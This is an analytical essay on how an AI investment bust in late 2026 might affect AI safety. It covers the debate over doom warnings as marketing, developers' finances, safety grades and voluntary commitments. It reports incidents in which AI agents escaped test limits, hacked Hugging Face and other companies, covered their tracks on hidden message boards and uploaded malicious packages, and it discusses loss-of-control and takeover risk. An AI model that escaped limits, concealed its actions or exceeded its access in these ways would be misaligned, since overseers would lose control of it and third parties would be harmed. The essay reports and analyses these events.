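The argument became prominent in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

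Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) accepts that both men are sincere but denies the danger they describe. In his view, a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may find it convenient to describe a model as if it wanted something, but he thinks they are wrong to treat that want as a real cause that could make the model resist being switched off.

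Seymour's objection is weaker than it looks, because a system can do harm without an inner life. A program that reliably acts to complete a task and gets around obstacles is a problem whether or not "goal" is the right word. His argument is stronger against confident predictions that such behaviour will develop into a wish to eliminate humans.

In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call the fear of an AI apocalypse a story told by big technology companies. They quote the book *The AI Con*, which describes "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of the same coin because both believe that AI is inevitable and will be autonomous and powerful.

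Andrew Ng, who co-founded the online education company Coursera, listed three business motives for spreading fear about AI: it brings publicity, convinces investors that the technology is powerful, and may persuade governments to restrict the free models that compete with expensive ones. According to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he dismissed claims about human extinction but agreed that engineers had important work to do on controlling AI systems.

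Marcus has long doubted that language models alone will lead to human-level AI, but he accepts that AI already causes harm and poses many real risks, and he presumes that machines will eventually become superintelligent. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects the prediction of human extinction by 2030 because he has never seen a convincing account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. He also argues that a decade of such warnings has enriched the frontier developers, since investors "toss in billions more" each time, and that the resulting concentration of power is dangerous.

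Michael Vermeer, who studies emerging technologies at the research organisation RAND, holds a similar view. He describes forecasts of extinction as prophecies that depend on untestable assumptions, according to *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). But he and his colleagues conceded in an earlier paper that they could not rule out extinction.

If the market crashed, someone who agrees with Seymour could see the crash as the end of a sales campaign and feel free to ignore AI risk, but someone who agrees with Marcus would still want rules for the harms he considers real.

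Scott Alexander replied to the marketing argument in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He points out that Dario Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology, and that Sam Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival ten months before he started OpenAI. Independent experts worry too. Alexander cites a survey in which over half of AI researchers, mostly academics, saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. That figure is the top of the survey's range, 38% to 51% depending on the wording of the question, but even 38% is too many researchers for a corporate plot to explain.

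This is good evidence that executives did not invent the fear to sell products. But it doesn't refute Serazio's (2026) subtler claim, in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, that a sincere warning can also work as advertising. He jokes that an AI system that could end civilisation can surely handle some work emails.

It is unclear whether the warnings help sales. Big Technology argues that they would be "a massive failure" as marketing, because they encourage politicians to pause data centres and they threaten the companies' plans to sell shares. Howell (2026), in *Time is running out for the AI house of cards*, suspects that Amodei wants a cartel, but doubts that investors would put money into an industry that admits to such large liabilities. He quotes Altman saying in September that, given the safety concerns, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".

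Anthropic's share sale in November suggests the opposite. The Los Angeles Times reported that a leaked copy of the prospectus included a warning about "existential risks to humanity", yet investors reportedly ordered several times the stock on offer. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Channel 4 News that people were buying because they were afraid, and compared the sale to the last plane out of Saigon. The warning is poor evidence of a sales tactic, though, because companies list every serious risk in a prospectus so that shareholders can't sue them later for leaving it out.

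A motive for giving a warning does not make the warning false. A locksmith who warns people about burglars wants to sell locks, but the warning may still be accurate.

People can also tire of warnings even if there is no bust. Serazio notes that prominent researchers and executives called for a halt to the most powerful AI experiments in March 2023, in much the same language that Coxon used three and a half years later.

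### The AI winters

AI researchers have lost public trust before, in slumps called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, and concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises. Programs that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively. Britain then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities, and large-scale public funding did not return until 1983. The US military's research agency also cut its AI spending in the mid-1970s, partly because Congress wanted it to fund work with a direct military use.

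In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and on Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run AI software. The next AI winter began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines collapsed because cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same work. The US military's research agency cut its AI funding again at about the same time. Well into the 2000s, some researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and called their work machine learning or informatics, because they did not want to look like dreamers.

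The collapse of 1987 is the better precedent for Leicht's argument. The makers of Lisp machines failed largely because of cheaper competition, which was no evidence against AI, yet the whole field's reputation suffered. But expert systems had also disappointed their buyers, because they were costly to maintain and often failed on unusual cases. In both winters the technology had fallen short of what its supporters promised, so the loss of trust was partly deserved.

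The AI winters mainly discredited people who had promised success. Few researchers were campaigning against dangerous AI at the time, so we can't tell from that period how a winter affects the reputations of people who do. In 1984, two leading researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, warned colleagues that excessive enthusiasm would end in a winter, and they were right. Their example supports Todd's advice to predict a crash before it comes.

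### Warnings during the 2026 sell-off

Senior people in AI still spoke publicly about its risks when prices fell in late 2026. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. Senator Bernie Sanders made the same demands and cited an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity.

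Both politicians treated a warning from an AI executive as a reason to act, even though AI shares had been falling for weeks. Their responses are weak evidence about Congress as a whole, because Sanders had wanted a ban before the sell-off began. The bipartisan outline that became the SAFE AI Act, also from November, is stronger evidence.

Wang also met some scepticism. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said the real danger was the people who control the technology. In Common Dreams's account, neither objection relied on the fall in share prices.

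Critics of the safety movement thought its influence was growing. On 16 November, Bender and Hanna complained in *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), on their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that leading Democrats had responded to the elections by moving closer to technology companies and "AI safety" advocates. Bender and Hanna would have had good reason to celebrate if the sell-off had discredited those advocates.

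The main US polls can't yet settle the matter because they came before the fall. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. If the same pollsters repeat these questions in 2027, a large drop would support Leicht's view.

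A shift in liberal opinion before the sell-off weakens part of Leicht's argument. As late as February 2026, Kagan-Kans wrote in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left had largely refused to take AI seriously. But YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives slipped from 45% to 44%. Safety proposals may therefore have found the political home that Leicht said they lacked. However, the gap between the two groups grew from 3 points to 17, which could make it harder to win Republican votes.

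### Whether concern now has a separate basis

When Leicht wrote in August 2025, warnings about AI rested mostly on forecasts, but a year later people could point to events. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and attacked Hugging Face, planning the attack and a cover-up on hidden message boards. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in The Nation, describes other incidents that followed. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. OpenAI's agents also broke into RubyGems, which distributes code used across the software industry. Researchers said the agents uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

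The incidents seem to have changed minds well beyond the industry. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, a report on an October AI conference, Pariser (2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as a turning point that reached people far from the AI world. The leader of one AI developer told the conference that the attack had substantially increased his fear of losing control. Hinton compared it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and expected a Chernobyl to follow.

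The warnings may have remained persuasive in November mainly because an attack had already happened, and a fall in share prices didn't change that. A lawmaker who began to worry about AI because of the Hugging Face attack has no reason to worry less because CoreWeave's bonds have lost value. It also helped that models were still improving.

Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, extends the marketing argument to the incidents, arguing that stories about rogue agents also generate press and impress investors. But outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack and found it much larger than it had first seemed, a finding that is hard to explain as publicity for OpenAI. Ng accepts that the attack happened and considers it an engineering problem. He compares AI to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safe by finding and fixing one fault after another.

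The incidents show that agents can break into computer systems without permission and work together to do it, but they are much weaker evidence for warnings of an AI takeover. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, felt it was more than halfway to a full takeover. That is a judgement about where such behaviour leads, and critics like Vermeer can still call it untestable.

Politicians and journalists could take the visible dangers seriously and dismiss the rest. In early December the US National Security Agency warned that privately disclosed advances in AI were a significant threat to information security, and several technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption. TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate* took these warnings seriously but found no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI would wipe out life on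 earth. If a deeper bust made that attitude common, Congress might still pass rules on cyberattacks while proposals to restrict self-improving AI lost support.

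## Which developers would survive and what that would mean for safety

A bust would hit developers that need new investment to pay their bills harder than those with rich parent companies or years of cash. Developers also differ in how much they do to make their models safe, so the effect of a bust on AI risk depends partly on which ones survive.

### What each developer earns, holds and owes

Google DeepMind and Meta have the most secure funding because they can draw on advertising revenue. Alphabet's operations brought in about $165 billion of cash in 2025 and Meta's about $116 billion, according to the companies' annual results. OpenAI and Anthropic have no business outside AI to support them.

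| Developer | Cash from other business | Cash in hand | Spending already promised | Need for new outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | About $165 billion in 2025 | About $127 billion at the end of 2025 | Large building plans, which it can partly cut | Low |
| Meta | About $116 billion in 2025 | About $82 billion at the end of 2025 | Large building plans, plus rent | Low |
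| xAI (SpaceX) | Rockets, satellite internet, renting out computing | At least $75 billion raised in June 2026 | Unclear | Medium |
| Anthropic | None | Roughly $224 billion, counting its share sale | $901 billion | Low for several years |
| OpenAI | None | Perhaps $50–90 billion at the end of 2026 | About $665 billion | High |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | About $80 billion in late 2025 | At least $53 billion over three years | Low |
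| Zhipu and MiniMax | None | Roughly $600 million each from listings in January 2026 | Unclear | High |

Even Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the cash it held at the end of 2025 would last about three and a half years, but the company could end the shortfall much sooner by building fewer data centres.

OpenAI can't save much by cutting capital spending, because other companies build its data centres. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had only $46 million of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. At the end of March it had no debt, but it had promised to buy about $665 billion of computing and other services. To cut its costs, it would have to renegotiate or break those contracts. It also owns little that it could sell or borrow against.

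xAI, which makes the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX and gets some of its income from a competitor. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter that cites SpaceX's prospectus, reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs until May 2029. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion of that money at any time.

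Chinese developers differ as much as American ones in how exposed they are to a bust. Alibaba can pay for its models out of its other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Zhipu and MiniMax are much more exposed, since each raised less than 1% of what Anthropic raised in November.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and business partners including Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. Reuters put the total at $93.5 billion, and other reports put it at more than $100 billion. The higher figure probably includes extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy.

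Some of the money raised from the public went to existing shareholders who sold their shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected to receive $84.6 billion after fees if the shares sold for about $74 each. At $83 each, the same number of shares would bring in about $92 billion, including the private sale.

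Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* lists balances for the end of June that add up to the same amount, so the September figure may be the June one repeated, although a company close to breaking even could also have kept its cash steady. In June, Anthropic's cash, excluding short-term investments, equalled 80% of all the money it had ever raised.

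Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash, but most of them are years away. Of the $895 billion it disclosed at the start of November, about $70 billion is due within 12 months and $447.5 billion before the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. A week later the total was $901 billion, which excludes another $125–150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because that deal has no fixed dollar commitment.

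A bust could still affect Anthropic through its suppliers, leaving it short of computing power even if it had plenty of cash. The company warned investors that it might not get all the computing it has ordered if its partners can't raise the money to buy chips. For example, one company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

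### OpenAI's need for new money

In February 2026 OpenAI expected to use $25 billion of cash that year and $57 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). By December it expected to use $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. The expected two-year total rose only from $82 billion to $85 billion, but more of the spending now falls in 2026.

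The lower figure for 2027 depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). That now looks ambitious, since OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn. The longer-term outlook has also worsened. The February forecasts implied cash burn of about $179 billion between 2026 and 2030, but a company presentation from July put it at $278 billion.

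OpenAI announced a record funding round of $122 billion in March, but it may not have received all the money. Amazon promised up to $50 billion, and $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI listing its shares or achieving AGI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026).

SoftBank put $30 billion into the same round, and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* expects it to contribute to the next one. But CNA reported that SoftBank's shares fell 14% on 25 November, leaving them down more than 40% for the year. OpenAI is one of SoftBank's most important investments, so when OpenAI's value falls, SoftBank has less money to rescue it.

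*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI received the first $11 billion of its new $20 billion funding round on 6 November. By December the company had given investors more time to provide the rest. It also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

A stock market listing could solve much of this problem, but OpenAI does not expect to list until the first half of 2027. TechCentral.ie attributes the delay to Anthropic's listing, but Sam Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing two months earlier, citing concerns about AI safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). If Amazon's $35 billion depends on a listing, the delay also postponed that money. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25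 trillion unless the market improved quickly.

### How many months the money would last

The number of months a developer can survive without new funding is its cash divided by the cash it uses each month.

OpenAI does not publish its cash balance. Suppose it has received $87 billion of the March round, which is everything except Amazon's conditional $35 billion, as well as the $11 billion from November. If it uses $45 billion in 2026, it will start 2027 with

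87 + 11 − 45 = $53 billion

plus whatever it had left from 2025. If it then uses $40 billion a year, as it forecasts, the money will last

53 / 40 × 12 ≈ 16 months

The forecast implies total spending of $145 billion in 2027. If OpenAI still spent that much but revenue stayed at $50 billion, it would spend $95 billion a year more than it took in and run out of money in about seven months.

Anthropic would start with $224 billion, made up of $132 billion plus the $92 billion from the share sale. This estimate assumes that revenue stays at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year and that costs other than computing stay at about $23 billion a year. Computing costs $70 billion in the first year, and the commitments due after that, through the end of 2030, average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic would therefore use $25 billion of its money in the first year and about $71 billion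 a year from then on.

| | Starting cash | Cash used per year | Months until it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, revenue triples as forecast | $53 billion | $40 billion | 16 |
| OpenAI, revenue stays at $50 billion | $53 billion | $95 billion | 7 |
| Anthropic, revenue stops growing | $224 billion | $25 billion, then $71 billion | 46 |
| Anthropic, revenue halves | $224 billion | $59 billion, then $105 billion | 31 |

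Anthropic would outlast OpenAI even if Anthropic's revenue halved and OpenAI's tripled. Anthropic's revenue could fall suddenly, because 79% of its sales depend on how much customers use its models.

The OpenAI figures are probably too pessimistic. Amazon's $35 billion would extend the 16-month estimate to 26 months, and OpenAI would not keep spending as planned if its revenue stopped growing. But it would have to start cutting long before the money ran out. The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI was on track to use up the March money by 2028, which is close to the 16-month estimate.

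### Whether fewer developers would race less

If OpenAI or another developer dropped out, the rest might find it easier to slow down together. Going from six developers to three, for example, would reduce the number of pairs that need to trust each other from 15 to three. Each survivor would also have fewer competitors ready to overtake it if it spent longer on testing.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models teams competing to build advanced AI, who can go faster by skipping safety work. In the model, adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if skipping safety matters more than skill. But the danger also grows when teams know how far along their competitors are. A bust that left two evenly matched developers watching each other closely could still produce a dangerous race.

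The effect on safety would also depend on which developers failed. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. If OpenAI failed, Anthropic would lose the competitor that had publicly agreed to match its promise.

Competition from Chinese developers would limit how long the American survivors could agree to slow down. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones. US developers could probably slow down for a few months, then, without much risk of losing the lead, but a slowdown of several years would need China to take part.

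The survivors would also have more power over their customers. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic already receive 86% of what businesses spend on building applications with language models, and that Anthropic alone receives 55%. If most of OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic, a fault in one company's models could affect most of the market at once.

### Whether the safer developers would survive

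The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, asks independent experts to grade developers' safety practices. In 2025 it published two sets of grades.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| Meta | D | D |
| xAI | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Zhipu | F | D |

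Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with the best safety grades, were also the ones without a parent company to fund them, so a bust in 2025 would have threatened them most. By the end of 2026 Anthropic had enough cash to survive a long bust, but OpenAI did not. If OpenAI failed, the remaining US developers would include Meta and xAI, which had much lower grades and can draw on money from other businesses.

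The grades are only a rough guide to danger, because they rely heavily on what companies publish or tell the reviewers. OpenAI received a C+ about seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In both sets of grades, no developer received more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people.

A study published in August 2025 checked how well 16 companies had kept voluntary promises to the White House. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 17% to 83%, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary summary. OpenAI scored highest. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Eleven scored zero on that promise, while Anthropic scored 75%. Poor security would be especially dangerous in a bust, when a company might lay off the people who protect its models.

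Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR unpublished information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It thanked all four companies for allowing more access and editorial independence than in earlier assessments. Meta took part despite its low grades, so it may have become more open since 2025.

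Some people doubt that losing a safety-minded developer would do any harm. Geoffrey Hinton told Channel 4 News that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument for pressing on in case China gets there first. He would prefer to slow everyone down. If Anthropic's success pushes its competitors to move faster, its failure could reduce the risk even though its own practices are better than theirs. But that benefit would be small if a competitor hired its researchers and took over its chips.

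### What a buyer would do with a failed developer

A developer that runs short of money may find a buyer before it goes bankrupt. The buyer would get the staff, the model weights and perhaps the computing contracts, but would not have to keep the developer's voluntary safety promises.

The AI start-up Inflection shows how this can happen. It was one of the seven companies that signed the first White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of its staff and paid to license its models, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models. Its commitments did not transfer to Microsoft, but this mattered little because Microsoft had signed the same ones. A buyer from outside the original seven might have made no such commitments.

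Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 suggests that even conditions agreed in advance can weaken. DeepMind's founders got Google to agree to an ethics board, but Google never revealed who sat on it. The founders later spent years seeking more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. But Google's money also let DeepMind continue safety research that investors might not have paid for.

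Microsoft is an obvious candidate to take over OpenAI's work because it owns about 27% of the company. The two companies confirmed in February 2026 that Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's models would therefore probably remain in use even if OpenAI did not survive.

Anthropic would be harder to buy against its leaders' wishes. Its seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. These arrangements protect it from shareholders who want faster growth, but they would be less useful in a bankruptcy. A court would then have to consider Anthropic's unpaid suppliers, who would want the highest price for its assets. Amazon and Google would be likely bidders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that both invest in Anthropic,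 supply its computing, sell access to its models and compete with it.

State laws on safety frameworks and incident reports would still apply to a large company that bought a failed developer. Lawmakers could also require anyone who takes one over to keep its security and testing in place, much as the buyer of a chemical plant has to follow its permits.

### Safety promises before the sell-off

Developers weakened some of their safety promises while they had plenty of money. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached one level of dangerous models, it would define the safeguards for the next. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully defining those safeguards, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later version had replaced it.

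In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was worried about falling behind. It was not short of money, since investors were valuing it at $380 billion that month.

If a bust slowed Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, the company might gain a large enough lead to pause again. But if it left several developers evenly matched and desperate for customers, they would all have more reason to release models early.

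OpenAI accepted delays in the summer of 2026 even though it was using cash faster than planned. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused release preparations for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused most other work on its most capable models, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. At $45 billion a year, OpenAI uses about $1.7 billion of cash every two weeks, whether or not it has a new model to sell.

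This is fairly good evidence that a developer with weak finances can put safety first. But investors were still willing to fund OpenAI that summer, and politicians were demanding an explanation for the attack. Another incident might have harmed the company more than the delay did.

### Safety promises during the sell-off

The best evidence from the sell-off concerns Anthropic. In late November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. According to Mathur, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

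Anthropic had also postponed some model releases and delayed full internal use of an advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. The company planned to try waiting 14 days before using powerful new models to improve later ones.

Six weeks of the computing Anthropic has promised to buy in the coming year costs about $8 billion, but the delay costs much less because the company can meanwhile use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares rose 8% to $99 on the day of the announcement, according to a Financial Times report cited by HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

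Anthropic was not under much financial pressure, though, because it had just completed its share sale. It may also have made the decision before the worst of the sell-off. Its prospectus of 26 October already disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If this was the same delay, Anthropic kept to its plan as AI shares fell, but that doesn't show it would make the same choice with little cash left.

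Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have withdrawn its promise to embed outside evaluators. In November, Amodei proposed that the law should require them, with access similar to an employee's. It is unclear whether evaluators had begun working inside either company on those terms by 4 December. Outside assessments continued. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* reports that METR carried out a second round between August and October, but most of that work came before the sell-off.

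Evaluators also need to be able to publish what they find. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5 in 2025 but required them to get its approval before publishing results from that period, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company trying to raise money would have a strong reason to delay an alarming report. Listed companies are less free to do this because shareholders can sue them for hiding serious risks. If a bust kept OpenAI from listing, it would be short of money and wouldn't face that pressure to disclose.

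OpenAI will face a harder test than Anthropic did. It hopes to list its shares in the first half of 2027, and it needs a successful new model to get its revenue growing again. If the model fails a safety evaluation shortly before the listing and OpenAI delays its release, the company could lose both the sales and the investors it needs to stay in business.

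## How the cause of a bust changes its effects

People who disagree about what a bust would do are often imagining different busts. Remmelt Ellen and Benjamin Todd, for example, could both be right. Ellen pictured a crash that came after AI had disappointed the public, so he expected rules on very powerful AI to become harder to pass. Todd thought prices could fall while models kept improving, which would leave safety donors poorer and the danger from AI much the same.

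### Four possible causes

| Cause | Speed of progress | Chance of regulation | Safety funding | Credibility of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop improving | Slows before prices fall | Lower for rules on very powerful AI | Falls, but the need may fall too | Falls most |
| Credit becomes expensive | Slows after a year or more | Congress may focus on debt and accounting | Falls while the danger remains | Falls little if models keep improving |
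| Governments limit construction | Slows once current projects are finished | Some rules already exist, but voters may turn against more | Depends on which shares donors own | Changes little |
| One large company fails | Slows briefly, unless others fail too | Higher if the failure exposes wrongdoing | Depends on which company fails | Changes little |

If AI systems stopped improving, lawmakers would have good reason to doubt people who had forecast rapid progress. Donors would have less to give, but safety researchers would have fewer new dangers to prepare for. The existing dangers would remain. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone who has downloaded that model could keep using it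 even if Zhipu went bankrupt.

Expensive credit would hurt neoclouds and OpenAI first, while hyperscalers could keep building. It is probably the worst of the four causes for safety funding, because donors would lose money while the danger stayed the same. But people who warn about AI could still cite each new model as evidence.

If government limits on construction cause the bust, some regulation is in place before it starts. The limits also leave AI developers with money they can't spend on new data centres, which they might use to hire researchers. Expensive credit, by contrast, leaves them with less to spend on both chips and researchers.

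Suppose that in both cases training compute grows twofold a year instead of fivefold. With expensive credit, developers cut research and algorithms improve only twofold a year, instead of the threefold in the earlier example. With construction limits, developers spend more on research and algorithms improve fourfold. A 15-fold rise in effective compute, which used to take a year, would then take

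ln 15 / ln (2 × 2) ≈ 1.95 years with expensive credit

ln 15 / ln (2 × 4) ≈ 1.30 years with construction limits

or about 23 months compared with 16. The figures for algorithms are invented, and extra researchers would help less if they had no chips for their experiments. Still, the same shortage of computing power could slow AI by different amounts depending on what caused it.

Construction limits could also make later rules harder to pass, because people who lost savings might blame the limits, and AI companies would have a strong incentive to encourage that view.

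If a single company failed, competitors could take its place within months, unless the company's lenders and suppliers failed too. The effect on safety funding depends on whose shares become worthless. OpenAI's failure would wipe out most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth, but donors who own Anthropic shares might gain from the loss of a competitor. Anthropic's failure would reduce the wealth of many safety donors at once.

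A failed developer's safety teams might also break up. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the documented workweeks the company's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Another company might hire a failed developer's safety researchers without giving them the same work.

### Short falls and long ones

The harm from a bust could come sooner than the benefits. Donors lose wealth on the day prices fall, and critics can start calling AI warnings hype the same week. AI development would take a year or more to slow. A fall that lasted six months and spared the large companies might therefore set back safety work somewhat and hardly slow AI. Congress would probably not finish a law in that time, since even Sarbanes-Oxley took more than two years.

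Several years without new capital would slow every later stage of AI development and give legislators time to act, but a long bust would also do the most damage to safety funding. Suppose a safety charity spends $6 million a year, has $6 million in savings and loses half its grants. Its savings would cover the $3 million annual gap for two years. In a five-year bust, it would have to work on half its old budget for the last three years, even though the slowdown would give its work more time to have an effect.

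### Whether AI progress slowed during the 2026 sell-off

Expensive credit is the cause that best fits the 2026 sell-off, and fear of limits on construction deepened the fall in early November. On 4 December, news of OpenAI's weak revenue made the failure of a large company seem more likely, but no large company had failed. If a stall in AI progress also contributed, it should be visible in measurements of what the models can do.

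| Date in 2026 | Share prices | AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | The Nasdaq closes at its record | The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index is 169 |
| 5 November | The Nasdaq falls 5.5% | METR reports that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before |
| 9 November | AI shares are still well below their peak | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 on the index |
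| Week to 20 November | The Nasdaq falls 10% | OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2 |

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. About two months after GPT-6 Astra's release, Fable 5.2 beat Astra's record by five points, which is about four months' progress at that rate. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this gain is "just one data point". In *AI #195*, a newsletter published on the day Anthropic listed its shares, Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the same level.

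Scores on the index also change when Epoch AI adds tests or revises its method. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but had risen to 169 by November. A gap of two or three points between scores published at different times may therefore mean nothing. The five-point gap is more reliable because both scores come from the same update.

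METR looked at the question from inside a developer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research, and it ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

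If METR is right, a shortage of new chips might slow progress less than older trends suggest, although the AI systems doing the research still need chips for their experiments. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also overlaps with Epoch AI's index, because it relies partly on how Anthropic's models score on the same kind of test.

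Tests with clear answers may exaggerate how useful the models are. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

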